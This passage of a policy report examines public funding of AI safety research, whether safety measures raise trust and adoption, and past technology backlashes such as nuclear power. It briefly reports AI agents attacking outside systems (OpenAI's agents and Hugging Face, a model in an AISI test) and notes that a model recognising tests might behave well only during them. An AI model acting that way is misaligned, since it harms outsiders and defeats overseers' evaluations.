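- **Japan** has an AI safety institute, and its education ministry supports a centre that studies the transparency and reliability of language models.
- **China** launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 to link existing universities and laboratories. No national total for Chinese safety research seems to be public.

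### Whether public money brings in private money

Good evidence on crowding in comes from medicine, defence and energy. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Review panels rank applications, but separate institutes fund them from their own budgets, so an application in one disease area can succeed while an equally good one in another fails. The researchers used these funding differences to compare fields that received more money with fields that received less. An extra $10 million in grants led to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies. Around half of the resulting patents concerned different diseases from the one the grant was for, so counting only patents in the original field would have missed much of the benefit.

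*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) examines how government-funded research affects companies' own research spending, using data on industries across OECD countries and companies in France. Because governments tend to support industries that are already promising, a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which often follow wars and elections and have little to do with an industry's prospects. A 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5%. Companies also employed more research staff, so the extra money didn't just raise salaries.

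In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants, and Howell compared companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. An early grant of $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and increased its revenue. The early grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes, while later grants of about $1 million had little effect.

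None of these results gives a reliable estimate of how public research funding would affect AI safety. A drug company can patent what it builds on public science, but an AI developer that improves a public safety test may earn nothing from the improvement. Defence ministries often buy what their research produces, which gives companies a customer. The energy start-ups in Howell's study were short of cash, while frontier AI developers can raise billions. The three studies measure patents, research spending and investment, not whether products became safer.

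A shortage of skilled people could weaken the effect of public funding in AI. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that US research spending raised scientists' pay, and calculated that estimates that ignore this could overstate the effect of public funding by 30 to 50%. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and Resolution acknowledges that its own hiring may make the shortage worse for other groups. Funding doctoral students and early-career researchers would increase the supply, but only after a few years. Kraprayoon proposes a US fellowship for them that would cost about $40 million a year, including small grants that some of the fellows would award.

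### Paying for results

A grant pays researchers before anyone knows whether they will succeed. Governments can also wait for the result, or reward companies' own spending.

| Tool | What the government pays for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | The first or best solution to a stated problem | Entrants must find the money first |
| Advance market commitment | A promised quantity of a product, once someone makes it | Officials must describe the product years ahead |
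| Procurement condition | Ordinary purchases, from suppliers that meet a safety requirement | Matters only to companies that want the contract |
| Tax credit | A share of what companies say they spend on research | Companies can relabel other work |

Prizes work well when officials can recognise a solution but don't know who will find it. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a long desert course. No car got further than eight miles, and DARPA kept the prize. The next year five cars finished the course, and a team from Stanford won $2 million. But if an attempt costs $5 million and each team has a 25% chance of winning, the prize has to exceed $20 million to make entering worthwhile, and a university group that doesn't have $5 million can't enter.

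Advance market commitments have mainly helped products that were nearly ready. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that coverage in those countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Companies had already developed the pneumococcal vaccines, so the promise mostly sped up production. Kraprayoon suggests similar commitments for building secure facilities to train large models, a project for which engineers can define clear milestones.

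Instead of fining developers that don't meet a spending requirement, a government could make contracts conditional on meeting it. In the running example, meeting a $230 million requirement would leave the developer about $81 million worse off than ignoring it. A contract open only to developers that meet the requirement would therefore change the developer's decision if it brought in more than $81 million of profit.

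In the example, a 50% tax credit would have the same effect as the 50% subsidy if the developer claimed it only for real safety work. If the developer relabelled $161 million of ordinary engineering as safety work, taxpayers would pay it an extra $80 million for no additional safety. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a tax cut for companies whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that about 24% of the research spending these companies reported was relabelled expenses.

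Payment for results works better than a grant mainly when officials can test for the result. They can check whether a switch halts an agent or whether a facility keeps intruders out, so a prize or purchase commitment could work for either. A prize for the best-behaved model would be risky, because a model that can recognise tests might behave well only during them. Grants are also better for open-ended research and for negative results, such as the finding that midtraining is fragile, because no funder would offer a prize for these in advance.

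### Access to models and computing power

Some researchers need computing power more than money for salaries. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a 2026 study by the nonprofit Geodesic Research, was possible only because AISI granted time on a UK supercomputer, according to its acknowledgements. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits in addition to its grants, according to DIGIT. A wider UK scheme gives researchers and start-ups free public computing power.

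Access to the models themselves is harder to buy. Outsiders can usually send questions to a commercial model, but they can't inspect its internal computations or repeat its training. A government could build its own frontier model, but that would cost far more than any of these grant programmes. Kraprayoon suggests a consortium in which companies contribute models and computing credits. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies could use the results commercially.

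In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring companies to release a small "analog" of each frontier model, trained on the same data and 0.5 to 5% of its size. They estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) would cost about $93,000 to make and publish. They cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed a hidden harmful behaviour in a very small model, then transferred the method to models several times larger, where it reduced the behaviour from nearly 100% of cases to under 5%. All four authors work for Martian, an AI company.

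Results from small models can also be misleading. The smallest model Baines and colleagues tried, with 4 billion parameters, didn't respond to midtraining at any dose tested, while the larger ones did. A researcher with access only to the small model would have concluded that the method has no effect. Small models also lack the skill to do what Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, so they are of little use for studying that kind of failure.

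Companies have reason to restrict access to frontier models, because a stolen one could do great harm. Resolution expects that outside groups will need strong security before developers share their most advanced models with them. Security is expensive, which favours large organisations. A government can spread the cost by running a secure facility that many researchers use.

### Who the researchers depend on

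Researchers who rely on a company's money or models may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. In medicine, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of drug and medical device research and found that industry-sponsored work reported favourable results about 27% more often than other work. Part of the difference may come from which questions companies choose to fund.

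The Alignment Project reduces this danger by pooling money from many sources and leaving project selection to AISI. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence selection and only increased the number of approved projects that could be funded. But four of the funders are companies that sell AI models or computing power for them, and the advisory board includes a scientist from Google DeepMind. A fund that hopes for more company money next year may avoid projects its donors would dislike, even if nobody asks it to.

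Philanthropic money isn't fully independent of AI companies either. Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, receives money from the foundation Coefficient Giving. The foundation's chief executive expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Much of the future money for checking AI companies may therefore depend on how well those companies do.

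Researchers can have commercial interests of their own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) has three authors who work for Irregular, which tests models for AI companies and governments. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. Disclosure lets readers judge the advice but doesn't remove the incentive. Stronger protections include a contractual right to publish, grants long enough for researchers to keep working if they lose a company's favour, and model access that companies can't withdraw after a bad result. Public money makes these protections easier to offer, though governments can suppress findings too, as the US centre's unpublished assessments show.

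### Faster AI and slow grants

Safety research can speed up AI development, as training on human feedback did when it made chatbots more useful. In the running example, suppose new research makes safety work twice as effective but also leads to more powerful models. An accident would then do $20 billion of harm, of which the developer would still bear $2 billion. The risk of an accident falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the expected harm stays at $500 million, so the publicly funded research has not made the public safer.

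Funders can reduce this problem by favouring work that helps safety much more than capability, such as tests of whether an agent respects other people's systems. They can also review results before publication, as Resolution plans to do for findings that others could misuse. The overlap between safety and capability also helps safety methods spread, because companies don't need a law to adopt methods that improve their products.

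Delay is a more practical objection. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards, and the paper by Baines and colleagues appeared seven months after that. A project that examines a particular model may finish after customers have stopped using that model. Private donors can move faster. Resolution, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with the foundation. That grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. But Resolution had only one donor to persuade, while AISI had to compare more than 800 proposals and account for public money.

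Governments can award grants faster without giving up scrutiny. Kraprayoon recommends existing US schemes that award small grants quickly, and cites a finding that more than 10% of projects under an earlier scheme produced transformative results. UKRI, the UK's main research funder, is using staged payments for two general AI laboratories. Each gets about £8 million at first, and the rest of a budget of up to £60 million depends on an assessment in autumn 2026. Slow grants matter less for some subjects. A mathematical result about when a training method can be trusted may remain useful for decades, whereas a survey of one model's faults may be out of date within months.

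## How trust affects adoption, and adoption affects investment

Governments often defend spending on AI safety as a way to get more people to use AI. When the UK government announced the Alignment Project's first grants in February 2026, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said that alignment research tackles it. Kraprayoon makes the same case for American research funding, citing a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI. The argument has three steps:

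1. Safety measures lead people to trust AI more.
2. People who trust AI more use it more.
3. Wider use gives developers more money, and more reason, to invest in safety.

If all of this is true, safety and growth support each other, and a government doesn't have to choose between them.

### Whether safety measures raise trust

Most people say that safety measures would reassure them. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had safeguards, such as monitoring of its accuracy or a human who could overrule it. Assurance by an independent third party had the least support of the eight safeguards, at 74%. Greenberg's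 *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* reports that 72% of 3,513 people in a UK survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

These answers are people's predictions of their own reactions, and they may be wrong. People also have to know that a safeguard exists before they can react to it. In the Gillespie survey, 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country.

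People who thought the existing rules were adequate tended to trust AI. The correlation was 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But trusting AI may lead people to think the rules are adequate, rather than the other way around. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trust AI more want less regulation of it. Income may also explain part of the link. In the Gillespie survey, 69% of high earners thought the rules were sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners, and high earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI.

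Experiments give better evidence because researchers randomly assign who learns about which safeguard. For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two versions of the visit. The versions varied at random in six respects, including the AI's accuracy and whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it.

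In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with 340 US patients to compare labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat.

| What people learned about the AI | Rash diagnosis, Bracic and colleagues: change in the chance of choosing it | Heart monitor, Zhu and colleagues: change in the chance of accepting it |
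|---|---|---|
| A regulator had approved it | +11 points | +13 points |
| A clinician was present or checked the results | +18 points | +18 points |
| It performed well | +33 points (better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner) | +15 points (high accuracy, compared with low) |
| Medical experts vouched for it | +11 points (certified by the Mayo Clinic) | +9 points |
| The company looked for safety problems in advance instead of reacting to them | Not tested | No significant effect |

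Approval by a regulator clearly helped, but good performance and a human in charge mostly helped at least as much. The last row shows that patients gave the company no credit for looking for faults in advance, which is much of what safety investment pays for. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that trust will reward careful companies. Most AI standards also concern internal processes of this kind.

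The effect of approval also varied in the heart-monitor study, where it raised acceptance by 20 points among people who read health information easily but by only 6 points among those who found it harder. About 78% of the participants had a university degree, so the average effect across the population may be smaller.

Both studies put two AI products side by side, which draws attention to any difference between them. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) showed each person only one adviser. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it the adviser could invest for them. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. The second got one certified by TÜV, a German inspection body well known for testing cars. The third got one with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a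 system behaves as specified for every possible input. The fourth got a human adviser.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested (€) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | 51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 54,454 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 56,020 |
| Human | 3.27 | 59,696 |

The differences among the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance. Participants later learned whether the adviser had made or lost money over five years, and this affected their trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. The certificate may have had less effect because participants were told that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. But that is true of most certificates, and an honest regulator would have to say something similar.

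Other studies of labels have had mixed results. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" did not significantly change whether people felt positive about it or thought it served their interests. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study in which labels raised trust and another in which they didn't. This may be because labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems. People who already trust a system have little need of a label, and those who strongly distrust it won't be persuaded by one.

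Accurate information can also lower trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that tended to agree with and flatter its users. The 2,610 participants saw either no label, a notice that they were dealing with AI, or a warning about the flattery, with or without a description of its effects. The plain notice made no measurable difference. The warning about flattery reduced trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a person with average trust to about the 43rd percentile. It also made participants slightly less likely to say they would return to the chatbot.

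The warnings did little to reduce the chatbot's influence on people's views. A developer that published such a warning would therefore lose a little goodwill and leave its users about as exposed to flattery as before.

### Whether people use what they trust

People who trust AI use it more. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, the correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust could account for at most about a quarter of the differences in use. Tausch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between trust in the adviser and the amount invested. Some of this correlation may arise because people come to trust a tool after finding it helpful.

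Many people use AI without trusting it. In the 47 countries, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Gillespie and colleagues had asked similar questions in 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Over the next two years, trust fell while use rose in those countries.

| Share of people in 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI | 52% | 43% |
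| Consider AI trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Employees who say their organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

Respondents may have understood "AI" differently in the two years. In 2022 it might have suggested a navigation app, and by 2024 it probably suggested a chatbot that sometimes makes things up. But even if trust in each product held steady, the figures show that use can grow quickly without a rise in trust.

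One reason is that the person who uses AI often isn't the person who chose it. An employer buys a system for its staff to use, or a hospital installs one and patients have no say. Half of employees in the survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. People may also have no alternative, as when a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot.

Confidence in a tool's ability is enough for tasks where mistakes do little harm, so someone can let a chatbot draft an invitation and still refuse to let it choose a medicine. In the 47-country survey, 65% of people thought AI systems were technically capable, but only 52% thought they were safe and ethically sound.

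The philosopher Onora O'Neill described the same gap between words and behaviour in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She pointed out that people who told pollsters they distrusted companies and public bodies still drank tap water and ate supermarket food, and she doubted that such polls measured trust very well.

Distrust also seems to be a minor reason for not using AI at work. Gillespie and colleagues asked the 27% of employees who never used it why, and allowed more than one answer. Of these, 58% said AI wasn't useful or necessary for their job, while 12%, or about 3% of all employees, said they didn't trust it. Distrust was more common in several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, at 15 to 20% of non-users. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), which used US Census Bureau data, similarly found that companies'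 most common reason for not adopting AI was that it didn't apply to their business.

AI agents may be different. Bengio and colleagues describe concerns about reliability and security as leading barriers to their adoption. This is expert judgement rather than a survey result, but it makes sense, because an agent with access to the payroll can do damage before anyone looks, whereas an employee can check a chatbot's draft before sending it. The safety measures most likely to increase adoption are therefore those that help a company decide how much it can safely let an agent do.

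A safety measure can raise adoption among business customers without changing public opinion. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but accepts that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. It expects certificates to matter once they become part of the processes that control purchases and investment. If a hospital group's purchasing rules require a certificate, the seller of the drug-dose assistant needs one whether or not patients have heard of it.

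### Deserved trust and misplaced trust

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. O'Neill argued in a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, that more trust is a poor goal, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. She thought people should trust only those who deserve it, which requires evidence of whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. By that standard, a campaign to raise trust would not solve the problem of patients who ignored how the heart-monitor company managed safety.

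*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* argues that the EU's AI Act wrongly equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Experts can judge a system's risks acceptable even when a patient has no good reason to rely on it.

Too much trust is already a problem. About two-thirds of employees in the 47-country survey said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work.

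Extra trust can cancel out an improvement in reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital assistant gets one dose in 100 wrong and doctors catch nine out of ten errors. Then 10 wrong doses in every 10,000 reach patients. If the developer halves the error rate to one in 200, but the doctors now trust the assistant more and catch only half of its errors, the number of wrong doses that reach patients rises to 25 in 10,000.

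Certificates can contribute to misplaced trust. Tausch and colleagues describe a study of early online shops in which customers took a seal for secure business practices as a guarantee of good products. In their own experiment, people with a formally verified adviser were more confident that they knew how it worked, although few could have followed a mathematical proof.

Too little trust also hurts users. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, some participants did worse because they made too little use of good AI systems. A policy that helped people tell good systems from bad ones would raise trust in some products and lower it in others, so average trust is a poor measure of its success.

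### Whether wider use raises investment

In the running example, wider use leads the developer to spend more on safety. Suppose twice as many people use its model, and an accident therefore does twice the damage. The developer's own loss rises to $4 billion, as it did under the transparency law, so the developer again spends about $139 million and the chance of an accident falls to 2.5%.

But this time the total loss to society doubles as well, from $10 billion to $20 billion, which raises the best level of spending for society from $230 million to about $300 million. The gap between that and what the developer spends stays at $161 million. Expected harm also stays at $500 million, because the damage doubles but the risk halves.

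This result comes from the risk formula rather than the particular numbers chosen. The developer always stops spending once its own expected loss has fallen to $100 million. Society's expected loss is five times the developer's, so it settles at $500 million however popular the model becomes. It will fall further only if the developer bears a larger share of it.

| What happens (illustrative) | Developer's loss in an accident ($ billion) | Society's loss ($ billion) | Developer's safety spending ($ million) | Chance of accident | Expected harm ($ million) |
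|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 10 | 69 | 5% | 500 |
| Use doubles, and both losses double | 4 | 20 | 139 | 2.5% | 500 |
| Use doubles, but the developer's loss doesn't change | 2 | 20 | 69 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Use doubles, and the developer's share of the loss rises from 20% to 40% | 8 | 20 | 208 | 1.25% | 250 |

The third case could arise if customers had become too dependent on the model to leave after an accident, or if the developer couldn't pay more than $2 billion in damages. Growth then makes the public less safe. Growth has the same effect when a small developer's stake is still below the $1 billion at which safety spending starts.

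The second case is better than it looks, because twice as many people benefit from the model while total expected harm stays the same, which halves the expected harm per user. Adoption need not widen the gap in investment, although it does not close it.

Higher revenue alone raises investment in safety less than governments tend to assume, because it gives a company the means to pay for safety work but no new reason to do it. Revenue matters more for a developer that is short of cash or would otherwise be too poor to pay damages in full.

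### When slower adoption is better

If wider use can raise the harm from an accident, a government may not want the fastest possible adoption. Economists disagree about this, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover a technology's dangers.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that makes many industries more productive but might turn out to be dangerous. Waiting has value because society learns about the danger over time, and an industry that has adopted the technology may be unable to go back. The best path for adoption starts slowly and speeds up as time passes without a disaster and people become more confident.

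Surprisingly, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power. A more capable AI system is worth more, but it also does more harm when someone misuses it.

In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on the technology in all industries would help, but generally not enough, because the harm that companies ignore varies by industry. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, combining a tax with limits on use in particular sectors might work best.

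Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, examines the case where people can discover a harm only by using the technology. Waiting then teaches them nothing, while faster adoption both brings the benefits and reveals the problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

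In an invented example, a region's hospitals could use a new AI system for ten years. If the system is sound, it is worth $100 million a year. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault. If it does and every hospital uses it, the fault would cause $1.5 billion of harm in the first year, and the hospitals would then abandon the system.

| What the region does | What it knows before every hospital uses the system | Expected net benefit ($ million) |
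|---|---|---|
| Starts in every hospital now | Nothing | 750 |
| Waits a year while researchers find out whether the system is sound | Whether it is sound | 810 |
| Waits a year, but only real use would reveal the fault | Nothing | 660 |
| Tries it in a tenth of the hospitals for a year | Whether it is sound | 804 |

Waiting is the best choice if research can find the fault, but otherwise it is the worst. The trial does almost as well as successful research, and it works even when only real use reveals the problem. Starting everywhere at once becomes more attractive if hospitals can reverse the decision. If they could spot the fault and switch the system off after two months, limiting the harm to $250 million, this option would be worth $875 million. Controllability therefore has economic value of its own, because it makes faster adoption safer.

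In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans opposes a pause and calls for more small-scale experiments that can identify harms while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles support a similar policy for a different reason in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They show that a tax on expected harm can't produce the best outcome when developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. Under their policy, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a controlled trial. If it requires a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

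Trials work best for harms that are frequent and confined to the trial sites. If a fault would cause one disaster every ten years when every hospital used the system, a trial in a tenth of the hospitals would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it in a year. An agent that attacks outsiders would cause harm beyond the trial hospitals, as AISI's test showed. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly is stronger for dangers like these, provided researchers use the time to learn something.

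### Whether strict rules slow adoption

Many companies argue that strict safety rules slow adoption by raising their costs, which leads to higher prices and later releases. Tsoy's model partly supports this, because strict minimum requirements reduce the profits of both the provider and the downstream firms, so fewer firms may find AI worth using. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers some empirical evidence. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. But GDPR applied to almost every app, however small its maker, while the American laws on frontier AI put their main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million.

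Uncertainty about the rules may do as much damage as strict rules. Gans cites the fall in implant patents after the lawsuits over jaw implants as a sign that unclear legal risks can reduce innovation. Europe's late technical standards create similar uncertainty.

Experience in medicine suggests that strict rules and wide adoption can coexist. The FDA reviews many kinds of medical AI before companies may sell them, and Bracic and colleagues report that it has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices. Nobody knows how many more devices companies would have developed without the review. But patients in both medical experiments preferred approved products, so the review also creates some demand.

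Which effect is larger depends on the product. In the running example, a requirement to spend $230 million on safety leaves the developer about $81 million worse off than without the rule. Suppose it earns $1 billion in profit from the model. If official approval attracts enough customers to raise that profit by 10%, the developer comes out about $19 million ahead. If profit rises by only 5%, the developer loses about $31 million overall, and it may raise its prices or release the model later.

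## Why the public turned against some technologies

When people distrust a technology, it usually loses a few customers at a time. Sometimes distrust grows into a backlash, which is public opposition strong enough to restrict, delay or end the technology's use. Companies may respond by spending more on safety to win people back, or they may abandon the technology and stop paying for its safety.

American nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe and Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco all faced a backlash. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) alarmed many people in Britain in the 1980s, but the public continued to accept it.

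### What people fear and whom they believe

Death rates are a poor guide to what people fear. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power the riskiest. Experts, whose rankings closely followed yearly deaths, put nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. The League ranked X-rays 22nd.

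Slovic traced much of the difference to two qualities of a danger. People dread a danger that could kill many at once and that they didn't choose and can't control. They also fear one that is new, invisible or poorly understood. Both qualities describe a reactor better than a car, although cars kill far more people. Lennart Sjöberg objected in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that these qualities explain technologies' average ratings much better than they explain why one person worries more than another.

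Some accidents change an industry while others are soon forgotten, and dread alone doesn't explain the difference. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) argues that an accident's effects depend on how journalists, campaigners, scientists and officials interpret and pass on the news, and on how the public then reacts. People protest, sue or avoid the product, which can hurt companies that had nothing to do with the accident. The effects are largest after a signal event, an accident that people take as evidence of a bigger danger. The same process can also make a risk seem smaller. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, but few people worry about it.

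The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* criticises this theory for leaving it unclear whether the risk itself grows or the attention it gets. The term "amplification" can suggest that the experts' first estimate was right and everybody else overreacted, which isn't always true.

Slovic also argued that people lose trust faster than they gain it. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only item that raised trust substantially was one in which a board of local citizens and environmentalists received the legal power to shut the plant down. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same imbalance when they asked 396 people in Britain about GM food.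 But *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found evidence that people's existing trust in an industry matters as well as the news they hear, so a trusted industry may keep that trust after bad news.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), which covers cases from coffee to GM crops, Calestous Juma thought people resist a technology when its benefits seem to go to a few while the risks fall on many, or when it threatens their income or way of life. Martin Bauer compares resistance to pain, which draws attention to a problem in the body. On this view, a company that treats its opponents as merely ignorant loses useful information about what is wrong with its product.

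| Account | When a backlash is most likely |
|---|---|
| Dread and unfamiliarity (Slovic) | The danger is catastrophic, involuntary and hard to understand |
| Social amplification (Kasperson and colleagues) | An accident seems to reveal a larger danger, and many groups spread the news |
| Fragile trust (Slovic) | People discover that those in charge hid or denied bad news |
| Gains and losses (Juma, Bauer) | One group gets the benefits while another bears the risks or losses |

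### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Americans liked nuclear power at first. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, cites a 1956 poll in which 69% of people said they would have no fear of a nuclear plant in their community. Unfamiliarity is therefore hard to use as an explanation for the later opposition, since the technology was least familiar at the time of the poll.

Public opinion of nuclear power shifted as people heard experts disagree. Scientists argued in public about fallout from bomb tests, then about routine emissions from power plants, and from 1971 about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Meanwhile, manufacturers were selling reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts, although they had experience only with plants of 200 megawatts or less. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined the critics in 1972, and by one estimate press coverage of nuclear issues grew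 by 400% over the next four years.

The industry's collapse also began well before the accident, as figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* show.

| Year | US reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 (accident in March) | 0 | 6 |
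| 1980 | 0 | 15 |

Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their earlier article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, attributes most of nuclear power's decline to economics. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then by around 3%. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Borrowing also became expensive, which hurt nuclear plants most because they cost so much to build.

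Opponents probably contributed to those costs. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported that safety and environmental concerns had helped lengthen the average construction time from about seven years in 1970 to twelve. The effects of public opposition are therefore hard to separate from those of economics, even before 1979.

On 28 March 1979, cooling water escaped from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators misread the signs. A presidential commission later concluded that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on people's health. But the accident had all the features of a signal event. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown, had opened in cinemas 12 days earlier. Investigators found that a similar chain of events had begun at an Ohio plant in 1977, and that neither the manufacturer nor the Nuclear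 Regulatory Commission (NRC) had given other plants an effective warning.

The public was partly right about the danger. Days after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC estimated that 2 to 15% of the reactor core was damaged and that any melting of the fuel was insignificant. Large parts of the core had actually melted, but nobody saw the damage directly until engineers lowered a camera into the core in 1982.

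Just before the Three Mile Island accident, supporters of more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 53% to 29%, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985*. Afterwards, opponents were in the majority for the first time. Trust fell more slowly near the plant. In April 1979, 69% of local residents approved of how the government had managed the accident. A year later, after damning reports and the publication of what Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials had said during the crisis, only 32% did.

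This distrust nearly stopped the clean-up. Engineers had to release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building, and at a public meeting in March 1980 residents called NRC staff liars and murderers. Pennsylvania's governor then asked the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of nuclear power, to examine the plan. The group agreed that the release would not endanger anyone's health, and the work went ahead that summer with little trouble. Walker thinks the governor's approach eased people's fears. Residents had reason to believe the critics, who had nothing to gain from calling the plan safe.

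Investment in safety rose sharply after the accident. The NRC required better instruments, training and emergency plans. The institute that the utilities founded to inspect one another's plants began work in 1980 with a budget of $11 million a year. When operators at Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant were found asleep on duty in 1987, the NRC closed the plant for two years and the institute pressed the owner's board into replacing the company's top managers. Plants became more productive as well as safer, and their output rose from 58% of the maximum possible in 1979 to 90% in 2002.

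Utilities stopped investing in new plants, cancelling another 71 orders from 1979 onwards and placing no new ones for the rest of the century. But they still finished many reactors already under construction, so the number in operation rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The backlash made the existing industry safer and helped ensure that few further plants would be built.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

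Europe had strict rules for GM crops before any were sold there. From 1990, European law required a risk assessment and official consent before anyone could release a modified organism or put it on the market. The first GM food in British shops, a purée made from modified tomatoes, sold well. Two supermarket chains introduced it in February 1996, with clear labels and at a lower price than ordinary purée.

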